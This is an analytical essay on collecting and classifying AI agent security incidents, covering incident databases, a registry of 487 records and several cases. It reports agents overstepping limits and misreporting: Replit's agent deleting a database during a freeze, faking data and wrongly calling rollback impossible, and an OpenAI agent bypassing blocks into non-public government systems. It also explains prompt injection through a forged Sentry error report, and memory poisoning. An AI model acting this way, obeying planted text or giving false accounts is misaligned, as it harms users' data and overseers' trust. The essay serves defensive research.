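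Maheshwar wrote his timeline for AuthZed, which sells authorisation software. Of its nine entries, only the one on postmark-mcp describes theft from real users. The other eight describe flaws or demonstrations. His introduction mentions "security failures" as well as breaches, but he labelled the individual entries less carefully. He headed the WhatsApp entry "Exploited", then began it by explaining that Invariant Labs had demonstrated an attack with a malicious MCP server. He placed a flaw in a file-handling server under "Data breached & why", although he wrote only that sensitive files "could be impacted".

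Companies that sell defences have an obvious reason to call a demonstration a breach. But the academics did the same without that incentive, so haste and the need for a short description probably explain much of this.

These labels would badly mislead anyone counting cases. Someone who relied on them could record EchoLeak and the GitHub, Supabase and WhatsApp cases as four real-world incidents in which hostile text made an assistant give away private data, though none of the four has a known victim. A category for such attacks would still be justified, but these cases provide no evidence that criminals carry them out.

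### Asana: exposure without an attacker

The Asana entry in Maheshwar's timeline is harder to classify. In June 2025, Asana, a project management service, discovered a bug in its MCP server that could show one customer's projects, teams and tasks to another. Maheshwar attributes the bug to a logic flaw in access control, the part of the software that controls which accounts can see which data.

Suppose Dana's bicycle shop had used Asana, and she had asked her assistant to list the open tasks about wheel suppliers. The server might have also returned tasks from a competitor's account, even though Dana had done nothing wrong, the model's request was sensible, and its context contained no hostile text.

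If no attacker ever used EchoLeak, nobody lost data through it. The same reasoning fails for Asana, because customers could have exposed one another's data just by using the product. How to classify the event depends on whether the server ever returned one customer's data to another. Maheshwar describes the data as "potentially accessible", but again under a heading that calls it breached.

It is unclear from Maheshwar's description whether the server returned such data. If it did, the customer who owned the data suffered a realised harm, even if the recipient never noticed the extra tasks. Otherwise, Asana caught a vulnerability in time. A record based on this description should therefore state only that exposure was possible.

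The bug also shows a difficulty with the idea of a no-attacker failure, which can come from the model or from its connection to a tool. The model wrote a bad query in the earlier example of the four hundred deleted orders, but in the Asana case the data would have reached the wrong company even if the model had made no mistakes. A collection of model mistakes could reasonably leave the Asana case out, but a collection about tool-connected assistants should include it, because the assistant's connection to the tool exposed the data.

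### The Sentry study

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses it includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone who reads the code can use that key to send a false report. Some developers connect Sentry to a coding agent through MCP and ask the agent to fix the reported errors.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published in June, describes "Agentjacking", the company's name for an attack on this arrangement. Its researchers submitted a false error report with a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to investigate, the agent followed the advice and ran a command with the developer's permissions. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled and used for validation.

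A criminal's package could have taken the passwords and keys on the developer's machine and sent them anywhere. In tests, telling the agents to distrust what their tools returned did not help. Barak Sternberg of Tenet gave TechSpective (2026) his interpretation, which is that an agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation and so never applies the warning about outside data.

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker could presumably avoid the filter by using different text.

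Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept a false report, but Sentry normally accepts reports from anyone. Such an organisation is in danger only if somebody there connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet also reported that more than 100 agents acted on its false reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85 per cent across the most popular agents, which can't mean that 85 per cent of the 2,388 organisations were affected.

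Tenet writes that it saw the agents act "in controlled testing" while "breaching nothing", and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. It is unclear which organisations, if any, agreed to take part, because consent is not mentioned in Tenet's summary or by Hackread, Infosecurity Magazine or TechSpective. "Controlled" could mean that the organisations had agreed to the test, or only that Tenet controlled the package and kept it harmless.

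Several details suggest at least some organisations did not know about Tenet's campaign in advance. Infosecurity Magazine refers to over 100 "real-world targets", and Tenet writes about how easily agents can be hijacked "in the wild". VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that the campaign used responsible-disclosure headers and collected limited metadata instead of stealing secrets. VPNCentral is a minor site, but its account is the most specific on this point. Disclosure headers identify a message as security research, which is most useful when the recipient isn't expecting it. This evidence is suggestive at best, and it is not established whether any of the organisations consented.

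If everyone whose machine was attacked consented, Tenet's study is an unusually strong demonstration, because the attack worked on real machines with the permissions and defences their owners had in place. If some did not, Tenet ran its code on people's computers without their consent. "Demonstration" would then be too mild a word, because real parties were affected, even though the researchers meant no harm. A record should therefore show that researchers, not criminals, ran the attack, that by their count it worked at more than 100 organisations, and that it is unknown whether everyone affected consented.

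CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes Tenet's test as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies". Tech Jacks Solutions warned of "Active exploitation reported through June 21". It named no attacker and noted that it had verified its account from a single source. On CERT/CC's scale, such a warning would move the technique from "public PoC" to "active". Hackread dates the end of Tenet's validation period to 17 June, so the reported exploitation may have been the researchers' tests. TechSpective still called the study a controlled test in August.

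### Using demonstrations as evidence

The best reason to use demonstrations is that they can prove an attack works before anyone gets hurt. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the time the public learned of it. A list restricted to actual thefts would omit it, and people relying on that list might never check whether their own assistants can leak data through images.

Demonstrations also tend to be better explained than crimes. Ravia shows how his team got past each of Microsoft's safeguards, whereas the theft of Cline's publishing token still has no confirmed explanation.

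Repeated demonstrations can show that a weakness is common to many products. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. That is good evidence for a general threat category, even if the attack had no victims in any of them.

People who find vulnerabilities can also suggest useful distinctions within a category. Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, but proposes a narrower class, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this to the stack overflow, a kind of memory error, and argues that giving it a separate name allowed programmers to develop a specific defence.

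A demonstration doesn't show that attackers use the method. Researchers look for something new, preferably in a famous product, and may keep working long after a criminal would have stopped. Aim Labs first found a version of EchoLeak that required the victim to click a link, then one that required accepting an invitation to a website. Both could have stolen data, but the team kept looking until it found a version that required neither action. A criminal might have settled for the first version or sent an ordinary phishing email.

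Intrinsec's collection contains more research cases than real incidents for indirect prompt injection, but not for supply-chain compromise. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a count of demonstrations measures what researchers find interesting.

The history of SQL injection is a good reason to defend against demonstrated attacks now. But the claim that criminals will adopt these attacks too is still a prediction, and people who make it should say so.

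A demonstration is enough to justify including a category and to describe how the attack works, but not to rank that category above another by frequency or harm. The table shows the claims that could fairly be recorded for each case.

| Case | Label in circulation | Evidence status | Known victims | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Real-world exploit | Demonstration against a widely used product | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025 |
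| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Breach | Demonstration that relied on a broad access token | None identified | Narrower tokens limit the damage; a server fix is not established |
| Supabase MCP server, July 2025 | Real-world incident and data leak | Researchers' scenario; unclear whether they ran it in full | None identified | Optional read-only setting |
| Asana MCP server, June 2025 | Breach | Vulnerability that needed no attacker; actual exposure not established | None identified | Not established |
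| Sentry study, June 2026 | Active exploitation | Researchers' code ran at over 100 organisations, by their own count; consent not established | No known theft | Sentry filters one string; the underlying weakness remains |

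## Collecting reports and turning them into records

CPO Magazine described the Sentry study as a compromise of Fortune 500 companies, while Tenet called it a controlled test. Anyone collecting both reports must decide whether they describe one event or two, whether that event belongs in the collection, and which description to believe. These decisions can change the number of recorded incidents as much as attackers' actions do.

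In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) explain how they made these decisions for their catalogue of AI agent incidents. When they froze it for analysis on 5 September 2026, the catalogue held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022.

### Choosing sources

Suppose a fraudster steals the bicycle shop's customer list by emailing Dana's assistant, and a local paper reports it. Whether an existing collection includes the theft depends on where its maintainers look for reports.

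Editors of the AI Incident Database accept public reports of specific events in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), they record what the sources allege and do not decide whether it is true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 reports, and the incident numbers have since passed 1,800. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be over-represented.

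The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents through international news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the events into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor would probably miss a theft from a small shop, because such thefts seldom get international coverage. A flaw described only in a technical advisory gets none. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore presents its findings as patterns of media coverage.

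The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as one professional's private project. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, the collection covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly asks for cases with demonstrable harm, or in which secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. The theft from Dana's shop would qualify, but a flaw that a researcher reported quietly and a vendor fixed the following week is a less obvious candidate because it led to neither harm nor controversy.

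Vulnerability databases have the opposite strengths. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and GitHub's security advisories, whose numbers begin with GHSA, list flaws in software. According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit, CVE's main service is to give each vulnerability a consistent identifier that people can use to share and refer to it. A flaw in Dana's assistant would get one number whether ten thousand shops had lost their customer lists or none had. If the assistant had worked as its maker intended, with permissions Dana had granted, there might be no flaw to list.

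| Collection | What it counts | Main sources | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Specific events with alleged harm or near harm | Public reports, reviewed by human editors | Demonstrations and unexploited flaws, which its rules usually exclude |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | International news, sorted by language models | Events covered only by specialists or local papers |
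| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Public sources and submissions, reviewed by hand | Flaws that caused no harm or public dispute |
| CVE and GHSA | Vulnerabilities | Reports from vendors and researchers | The number of victims, and harm that involved no software flaw |

Adding collections does not always add evidence. For example, MIT's AI incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity. Because both rely on the same reports, finding similar frequencies in the two is not independent confirmation of how often something happens.

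Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE and GHSA advisories, researchers' disclosures, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, and court and regulatory records. Searching this widely is a sensible way to find events that a single source would miss, but it can't correct for the bias toward whoever publishes most.

The effect is also strong in a much smaller list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public material. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, so the difference is not evidence that its agents misbehave seven times as often.

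### What vendors agree to hear about

Many entries in vulnerability databases begin with a researcher's report to a vendor, so it matters whether vendors accept such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36 per cent) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18 per cent addressed AI security in their policies.

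The policies also differ in which problems they cover. Piao and colleagues found that vendors who took up AI problems usually accepted reports about model theft (90 per cent) and prompt injection (71 per cent). They were much less willing to accept reports about jailbreaking (27 per cent), which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, or hallucination (17 per cent), in which a model makes things up.

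Suppose a researcher finds that a hostile email can make Dana's assistant send out the customer list, and that the assistant sometimes invents a permission to delete orders. The vendor may well pay for the report on the email, fix the flaw and publish an advisory. It may reject the report on the invented permission as hallucination, even though deleted orders could cost a shop just as much. Someone who later searches the advisories for incidents will then find only the email problem.

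A researcher who gets no answer can still publish, as Khan did after more than five weeks of trying to reach Cline. Others may give up, or never look at a product whose maker offers neither a reward nor protection from legal action. Piao and colleagues did not measure how many findings are lost this way, but the losses seem to leave such vendors underrepresented in the records. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry, so a company can look worse because it handles reports well.

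In August 2026, Axios reported that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, was proposing a framework that would require participants to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). If the framework is adopted, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if agents become safer.

Preserved records would also help because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, reporting based on public data leaves out useful but sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. The gaps in the registry are consistent with this. For 390 of the 487 records, the public sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues also could not fill in the field for the level of access that the agent's tools had in any record.

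### What belongs in the collection

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

The classification of the tampered Amazon Q extension depends on whose definitions are used. Under the Atherton and McGregor rules, an attempted attack can count as near harm if a real target was in credible danger and a failed step prevented the damage. The syntax error in the hostile code looks like such a step, so the case could enter the AI Incident Database as an incident. It would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and an attack in the wild without realised harm under the registry's rules. All three classifications are reasonable, but a total that mixed them would mean very little.

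The collections differ more on whether to include proofs of concept. The AI Incident Database normally excludes them. Kumar and colleagues include them with a label, and list EchoLeak as a demonstration.

Editors of the AI Incident Database also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This test works well for a general collection because it keeps out ordinary data leaks at companies that happen to sell AI. Applied strictly, it might exclude postmark-mcp, because the malicious line of code would have copied the mail whatever program had called it. A collection about tool-connected assistants should still include that case, because the people at risk were using the package to connect an assistant to their mail and need to know that such packages can be malicious.

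Scope can also change a headline figure. The registry includes physically embodied systems that act on their own, and 43 of its 44 records of such systems that do not use generative AI involve realised harm. The share of records involving realised harm is 38 per cent across all records, but 32 per cent among the 441 records of generative systems.

### Agents used as weapons

The hardest question of scope is whether to include attacks in which the attackers bring their own agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group connected hacking tools to Anthropic's Claude Code as MCP servers and used it to compromise government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent ran the commands itself and worked out what to do next.

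A keyword search for incidents involving agents, tools and MCP would find the GTG-1002 case. The AI Incident Database lists it on its *AI agent systems* page, which is correct for a collection of harms that AI helped to cause. But GTG-1002 chose the tools, permissions and instructions for its own agent, and the agent did what its operator wanted, so there was no confused deputy. The victims would have been just as exposed without an assistant, and restricting what their own assistants could do would not have helped them.

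GTG-1002 did not exploit someone else's assistant, although it misused Anthropic's service. Anthropic has an interest in stopping this misuse and bans accounts for it, but it supplied the tool and was not the party whose mail or files the agent had permission to use.

Such cases therefore belong in a separate list from attacks on assistants, which they could easily outnumber. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 banned accounts that had used Claude for malicious cyber activity, far more than the number of records in the whole registry. The registry's rules seem to allow cases where attackers operate the agent, so some of its records of attacks in the wild may be of this kind.

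A useful test of whether an incident is in scope is whether the assistant belonged to the victim. The Nx attack qualifies because the malware prompted its victims' own assistants. The AI Incident Database's *Agentic threat actors* page describes a reported July 2026 case in which an intruder ran an agent called Hermes unattended inside the network of Thailand's finance ministry. That case is out of scope because the intruder had brought the agent.

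In another kind of incident, an agent intrudes without being told to. The AI Incident Database's *Information security* page includes a report from June 2026 that an OpenAI agent, while researching public spending on medicines, bypassed repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. This fits the definition of a no-attacker failure if the unauthorised access counts as harm to the agency, because nobody was attacking the agent and nobody is said to have asked it to break in.

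### Counting events and merging reports

In February 2026, Koi found 335 malicious skills on ClawHub that seemed to come from one campaign. A collector could record them as 335 incidents, as one incident, or as one incident for each person who installed a skill, though the number of people who did is unknown.

Kumar and colleagues count registry records, and a campaign gets one record however many packages, downloads or victims it involves. This stops a single busy attacker from dominating the collection, but it also gives an attack with hundreds of victims the same weight as a flaw that one researcher found in one product. Because each distinct vulnerability can have its own record, a researcher who reports thirty separate flaws can add thirty times as many records as a criminal who robs thirty companies in one campaign.

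Atherton and McGregor are more flexible, allowing one record for a campaign and another for a single event within it if that event has, for example, a victim or consequence that people would want to look up. This makes the database easier to search, but anyone counting its records would count some harm twice.

The next step is to find reports of the same event. In 2024, the AI Incident Database had roughly four reports for each incident, so counting reports would have badly overstated the number of incidents. Atherton and McGregor treat a later article, lawsuit or apology as further evidence about the original event, not as a new one.

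To find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, then for matching vendors and dates, and for similar titles. Comparing titles could easily miss a duplicate, since some writers filed the Nx attack under "Nx" and others under "s1ngularity". Matching vendors and dates can wrongly join two flaws that a company happened to announce together. Because no single clue is enough, a person reviewed every proposed link. The review merged 115 of the 602 candidates into others, which left 487 records, and the published files include each decision so that others can check it.

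The OECD's monitor automatically groups articles about the same event. Software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to a new one, and a language model decides whether any describe the same event. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. This is a serious limitation for security incidents, because a reliable explanation often takes weeks to appear.

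Matching records across collections can be difficult when some give less precise dates than others. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the fields in several collections and found that the AI Incident Database had a start and end date, while AIAAIC had only a year. With only the year to go by, two attacks on the same company in that year could look identical.

When someone exploits a vulnerability after its disclosure, Kumar and colleagues record the two events separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about realised harm. For Cline, this would suggest one record for Khan's disclosure and another for the unauthorised release eight days later.

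Duplicate reports can show roughly how many events a search has missed only if the sources are roughly independent. Biologists rely on a similar assumption when they estimate a fish population from the number of marked fish in a second catch. Security reporters read one another, so their reports are not independent. Kumar and colleagues make no such estimate, because their sources overlap and they did not sample them at random.

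### Admitting a record

For each record, Kumar and colleagues required at least one source they had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event or the demonstrated vulnerability. They preferred a source from a vendor, researcher, court or regulator, and accepted a secondary report when the original was unavailable. They rated 457 records as high confidence and 30 as medium. They could not retrieve a source for another 52 leads, so they left these out of every statistic.

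The quotation rule makes it hard to add an event that somebody half remembers or a language model has invented. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the collection's public website, also applies the rule to outside submissions. But a quoted claim can still be false. CPO Magazine's sentence about compromised Fortune 500 companies would pass because it is quoted from a page that anyone can retrieve. Kumar and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim.

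The OECD's method is more vulnerable to mistakes that newspapers copy from each other. A language model classifies each article about an event, and the event receives the most common classification. If two out of three newspapers describe a security demonstration as a breach, the OECD could record it as an incident, even if the second newspaper copied the first.

### Who acted, how it came out, and who was hurt

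The most useful part of the registry's design is that it records three facts separately.

One field records who acted. The agent may have taken the harmful action, as when Dana's assistant sends out the customer list. The AI system may have been the target, as when a thief steals its stored conversations. A person may have acted on the system's output, as when Dana pays an invoice because the assistant wrongly told her it was genuine. In a few cases, someone only got the system to produce a response.

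Another field shows whether the event became public as an attack or attempt in the wild, a failure with no attacker, a responsibly disclosed vulnerability (one reported privately to the vendor before publication), or a research demonstration. A third field shows whether any harm occurred.

In practice, how an event became public is a very good guide to whether it caused harm, but it doesn't settle the question, because an attack in the wild can fail and a demonstration can hurt someone.

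| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

The table shows why the overall figure of 38 per cent can't measure how dangerous agents are: it depends on which kinds of report the registry includes. Researchers seldom hurt anyone, while people mostly hear about an agent's mistake when it has done damage. If the registry had left out disclosures and demonstrations, the figure would have been 89 per cent, though the actual harm would have been the same.

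The five disclosures and demonstrations with realised harm are hard to classify. In one of them, AIR-2026-0018, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues keep it as a research demonstration but mark the harm as realised. This seems right, and the Sentry study could be recorded the same way if some of those organisations turn out not to have agreed to take part, with the researchers' good intentions in one field and the effect on other people's machines in another.

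The classification of AIR-2026-0036 is harder to defend. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a responsible disclosure with realised harm, because someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package. Their one-line description does not name the product, but it fits the Cline release. If it is Cline, an unknown outsider caused the harm, not Khan's disclosure, so a separate record of an attack in the wild would have been better. The record also lists the agent as having acted, which for Cline is a good inference but not confirmed.

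### How the sources change the result

For most of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a generative system was involved and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involve realised harm. A standard formula for sampling error gives a range of 20 to 29 per cent, but it treats every record as independent. When they instead resampled the records in blocks, grouping those first published on the same website, the range widened to 15 to 38 per cent.

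Removing the largest sources has an even clearer effect on the share of records that involve realised harm. The site embracethered.com, which publishes independent security research, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involves realised harm. Excluding it raises the share from 24 to 31 per cent. The ten largest sites together supplied about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 cases of harm, and excluding them all raises the share to 40 per cent (67 of 166 records).

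The 24 and 40 per cent figures both describe sets of published reports, so the second isn't a corrected version of the first. Neither includes a count of all the agents in use that did nothing newsworthy. The difference between the figures shows that the share depends heavily on how much a few publishers produce. If embracethered.com had published fewer reports, agents would have looked more harmful.

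The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records for assistants that only respond to a user and in 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous agents. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous.

Of the 83 records for assistants, 76 are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. The rest are attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker. Among these, harm occurred in six of the seven records for assistants and 30 of the 33 for fully autonomous agents. Those shares are close, and seven records are too few to establish a difference. The registry can't show that autonomy increases the danger, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it does. Autonomy may well increase it, since an agent that acts without approval has more chances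 to do damage.

### Comparing the registry with a set of tests

Kumar and colleagues intend the registry mainly for finding gaps in tests of agents, and they try this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent pairs each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might call. In every test case, the attacker's instruction arrives in the text that a tool returns.

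The registry divides the places where an attack or failure can occur into 12 surfaces, such as coding agents, MCP servers, installed skills and stored memory. Matching InjecAgent's tools to these surfaces puts 434 of its test cases under office assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents, with none under the other nine. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, while the registry also has 92 records of failures without one.

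InjecAgent tests indirect prompt injection, as it was designed to, so this doesn't mean it is badly made. The figure of three surfaces also depends on judgement, because all the cases run in the same general-purpose test program and Kumar and colleagues decided which kind of product each tool most resembled.

The comparison can still help someone choose tests. An assistant could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete four hundred real orders when Dana asks it to clear out some test orders. To catch that, a tester would have to vary the task, the state of the database or the assistant's permissions, without adding any hostile text. The registry can show that such tests are missing, but not how many to write, because its counts depend on what people chose to publish.

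### The makers' interests and the missing second opinion

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells products for securing agents, and that this is a conflict of interest for decisions about collecting and coding. They also use the registry to generate scenarios for their own method of testing agents, so it is convenient for them to find large gaps in a well-known set of tests. That finding is easy to verify, since anyone can check that every InjecAgent case has an attacker. Decisions that call for judgement, such as whether an unclear report counts as realised harm, deserve more suspicion. At the time of the freeze, a planned process for corrections independent of the employer was not yet working.

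The labels have had only a limited check. One person assigned or settled all of them, then a second person, who could see the existing labels, reviewed all 487 records. This is a good way to catch slips, but people tend to accept a plausible label that is already there. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not independent, so they report no rate of agreement. Piao and colleagues did a better check in their study of disclosure policies, where two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages before comparing results.

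The registry marks 113 records as debatable on who acted. Kumar and colleagues judged that the agent had acted in 380 records, and 33 per cent of those involved realised harm. To test how much the doubtful cases could change that share, they resolved every one in whichever direction moved it most, which gave a range of 27 to 42 per cent. They report no similar test for the label of realised harm itself. The catalogue and coding rules accompany the paper, so an outside team could label a sample without seeing the original labels and measure how often the two sets agreed.

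## Checking a report and testing the cause it names

The quotation rule that Kumar and colleagues use shows only that a source made a claim. To put an event in a threat category, an analyst also has to know what happened, in what order, and why. Finding this out can take a lot of work even when the victim posts about the event as it unfolds and the company admits it, as happened when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025.

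### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service for building software by describing it to an AI agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been using it for about nine days when he found that the agent had deleted his application's database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records were lost.

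The headlines described the destruction of a live company database. heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data were real but the application was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The user whose database Replit's agent deleted also got the data back, although the agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, still lists the result as "permanent data loss", so anyone using that entry to measure severity would overstate it.

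According to the same entry, the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. The Register dates the fake data to before the deletion, when Lemkin complained that the agent was using it to hide bugs. SaaStr reports that the agent also tried to conceal the deletion, so the entry may have merged two events.

The cause is harder to establish, because most accounts rely on what the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it. According to heise, it wrote that it had run a database push command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that Lemkin also asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, but Lemkin had already described what happened in his question. Such explanations can also be wrong, as the one about the rollback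 was. If the database did appear empty before the command ran, either a query had failed or something had already removed the records, but the agent did not explain which.

There is much better evidence that the agent deleted the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it had, and that this should never be possible. He had no reason to admit the deletion if it hadn't happened. But he didn't name the command, and NDTV quotes his promise of a postmortem to "determine exactly what happened".

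The best-supported explanation is that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live application at the time, as heise reports. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue. Masad announced that Replit would separate development from production, and Replit's documentation now describes separate databases. This change does not prove that the shared database caused the incident, since Masad also announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent.

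A careful record would list the deletion and the recovery as confirmed, the shared database as well supported, and the command and the "panic" as the agent's own account. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent "reportedly" deleted the database, which is more cautious than necessary now that Masad has confirmed the deletion.

### What an investigator needs

Investigators could probably settle most of the remaining questions from Replit's own logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) sets out what such an investigation requires, including a search for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and the agent's errors in taking in information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. For the Replit deletion, these causes might be a freeze that no software enforced, a database shared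 with the live application, and a wrong conclusion from an empty query. All three could have contributed, and each suggests a different remedy.

To test such explanations, they ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Much of this is private, so they separate what a report should contain from what a company should keep for investigators. The table's last column applies their scheme to the Replit case.

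| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it could settle about Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with timestamps | Which command ran, and whether the database was already empty |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, and links to public documentation | Records of changes, details of training, and a way to rerun the same version | Whether a recent update had changed the agent's behaviour |
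| Tool information | Each tool's version, and what it lets the agent do | The calls the agent made, the results, and the tool's state before and after | How the agent had access to live data, and what it did there |

Even a well-documented case can leave the cause unclear. EchoLeak's discoverers explained it at length, but when Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to it, they can't tell from the public material whether Copilot failed to recognise the email's instructions as hostile or recognised that they were and followed them anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might help to answer that, though they warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

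*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what reports of attacks on agents should cover. It adds the chain of delegation, the trust boundaries between components, communication between agents, and reads from and writes to the agent's memory.

When an assistant has memory, an attack can start long before the harm. Suppose a hostile email in March gets Dana's assistant to save a note that the attacker's address belongs to the shop's accountant. In October, she asks the assistant to send the accountant the customer list, and it sends the list to that address. The October log shows what looks like a normal request and email. To find the attack, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant saved to memory in March and where that information came from.

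When one agent passes work to another, the record should show who started the task and whose permissions each agent used. If Dana's assistant hands a refund to a separate payments agent, a description of the trust boundaries shows whether the payments agent was supposed to accept such a request without checking it. The messages between the two may contain a hostile instruction that one passed to the other, or they may show that the agents misunderstood each other even though both worked as designed.

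The logs also have to still exist when someone investigates. Under the EU's AI Act, companies are to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months would also be too short for the false note in Dana's assistant. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

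Public reports usually contain very little of this evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, the main public databases lack activity logs, system details and tool information. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that reports rarely include the model and its version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues know of no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents, so reporters have no agreed format for describing memory and delegation either.

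Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Logs can contain customers' data, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to disclose secrets in its report. They also want logs stored in a way that resists tampering, because a compromised agent might alter them. Both proposed lists are sensible, but neither group tested its list on a set of incidents with complete logs, so it is unclear how much of this evidence investigators would need in practice. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open which fields should be compulsory.

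### Checking 253 reports

Wang and colleagues had no access to companies' logs. They compared public reports with the best sources they could find, then rebuilt some of the incidents to test the causes given in the reports. They call their method ROGUE-AI.

Agents built on language models searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, another agent looked beyond news coverage for the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 records without changes and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

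In one of the two contradicted cases, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The corrections affect far more records, about three in ten. Few of them would move an event to another category, but a wrong date can hide a duplicate and a wrong number can distort an estimate of losses.

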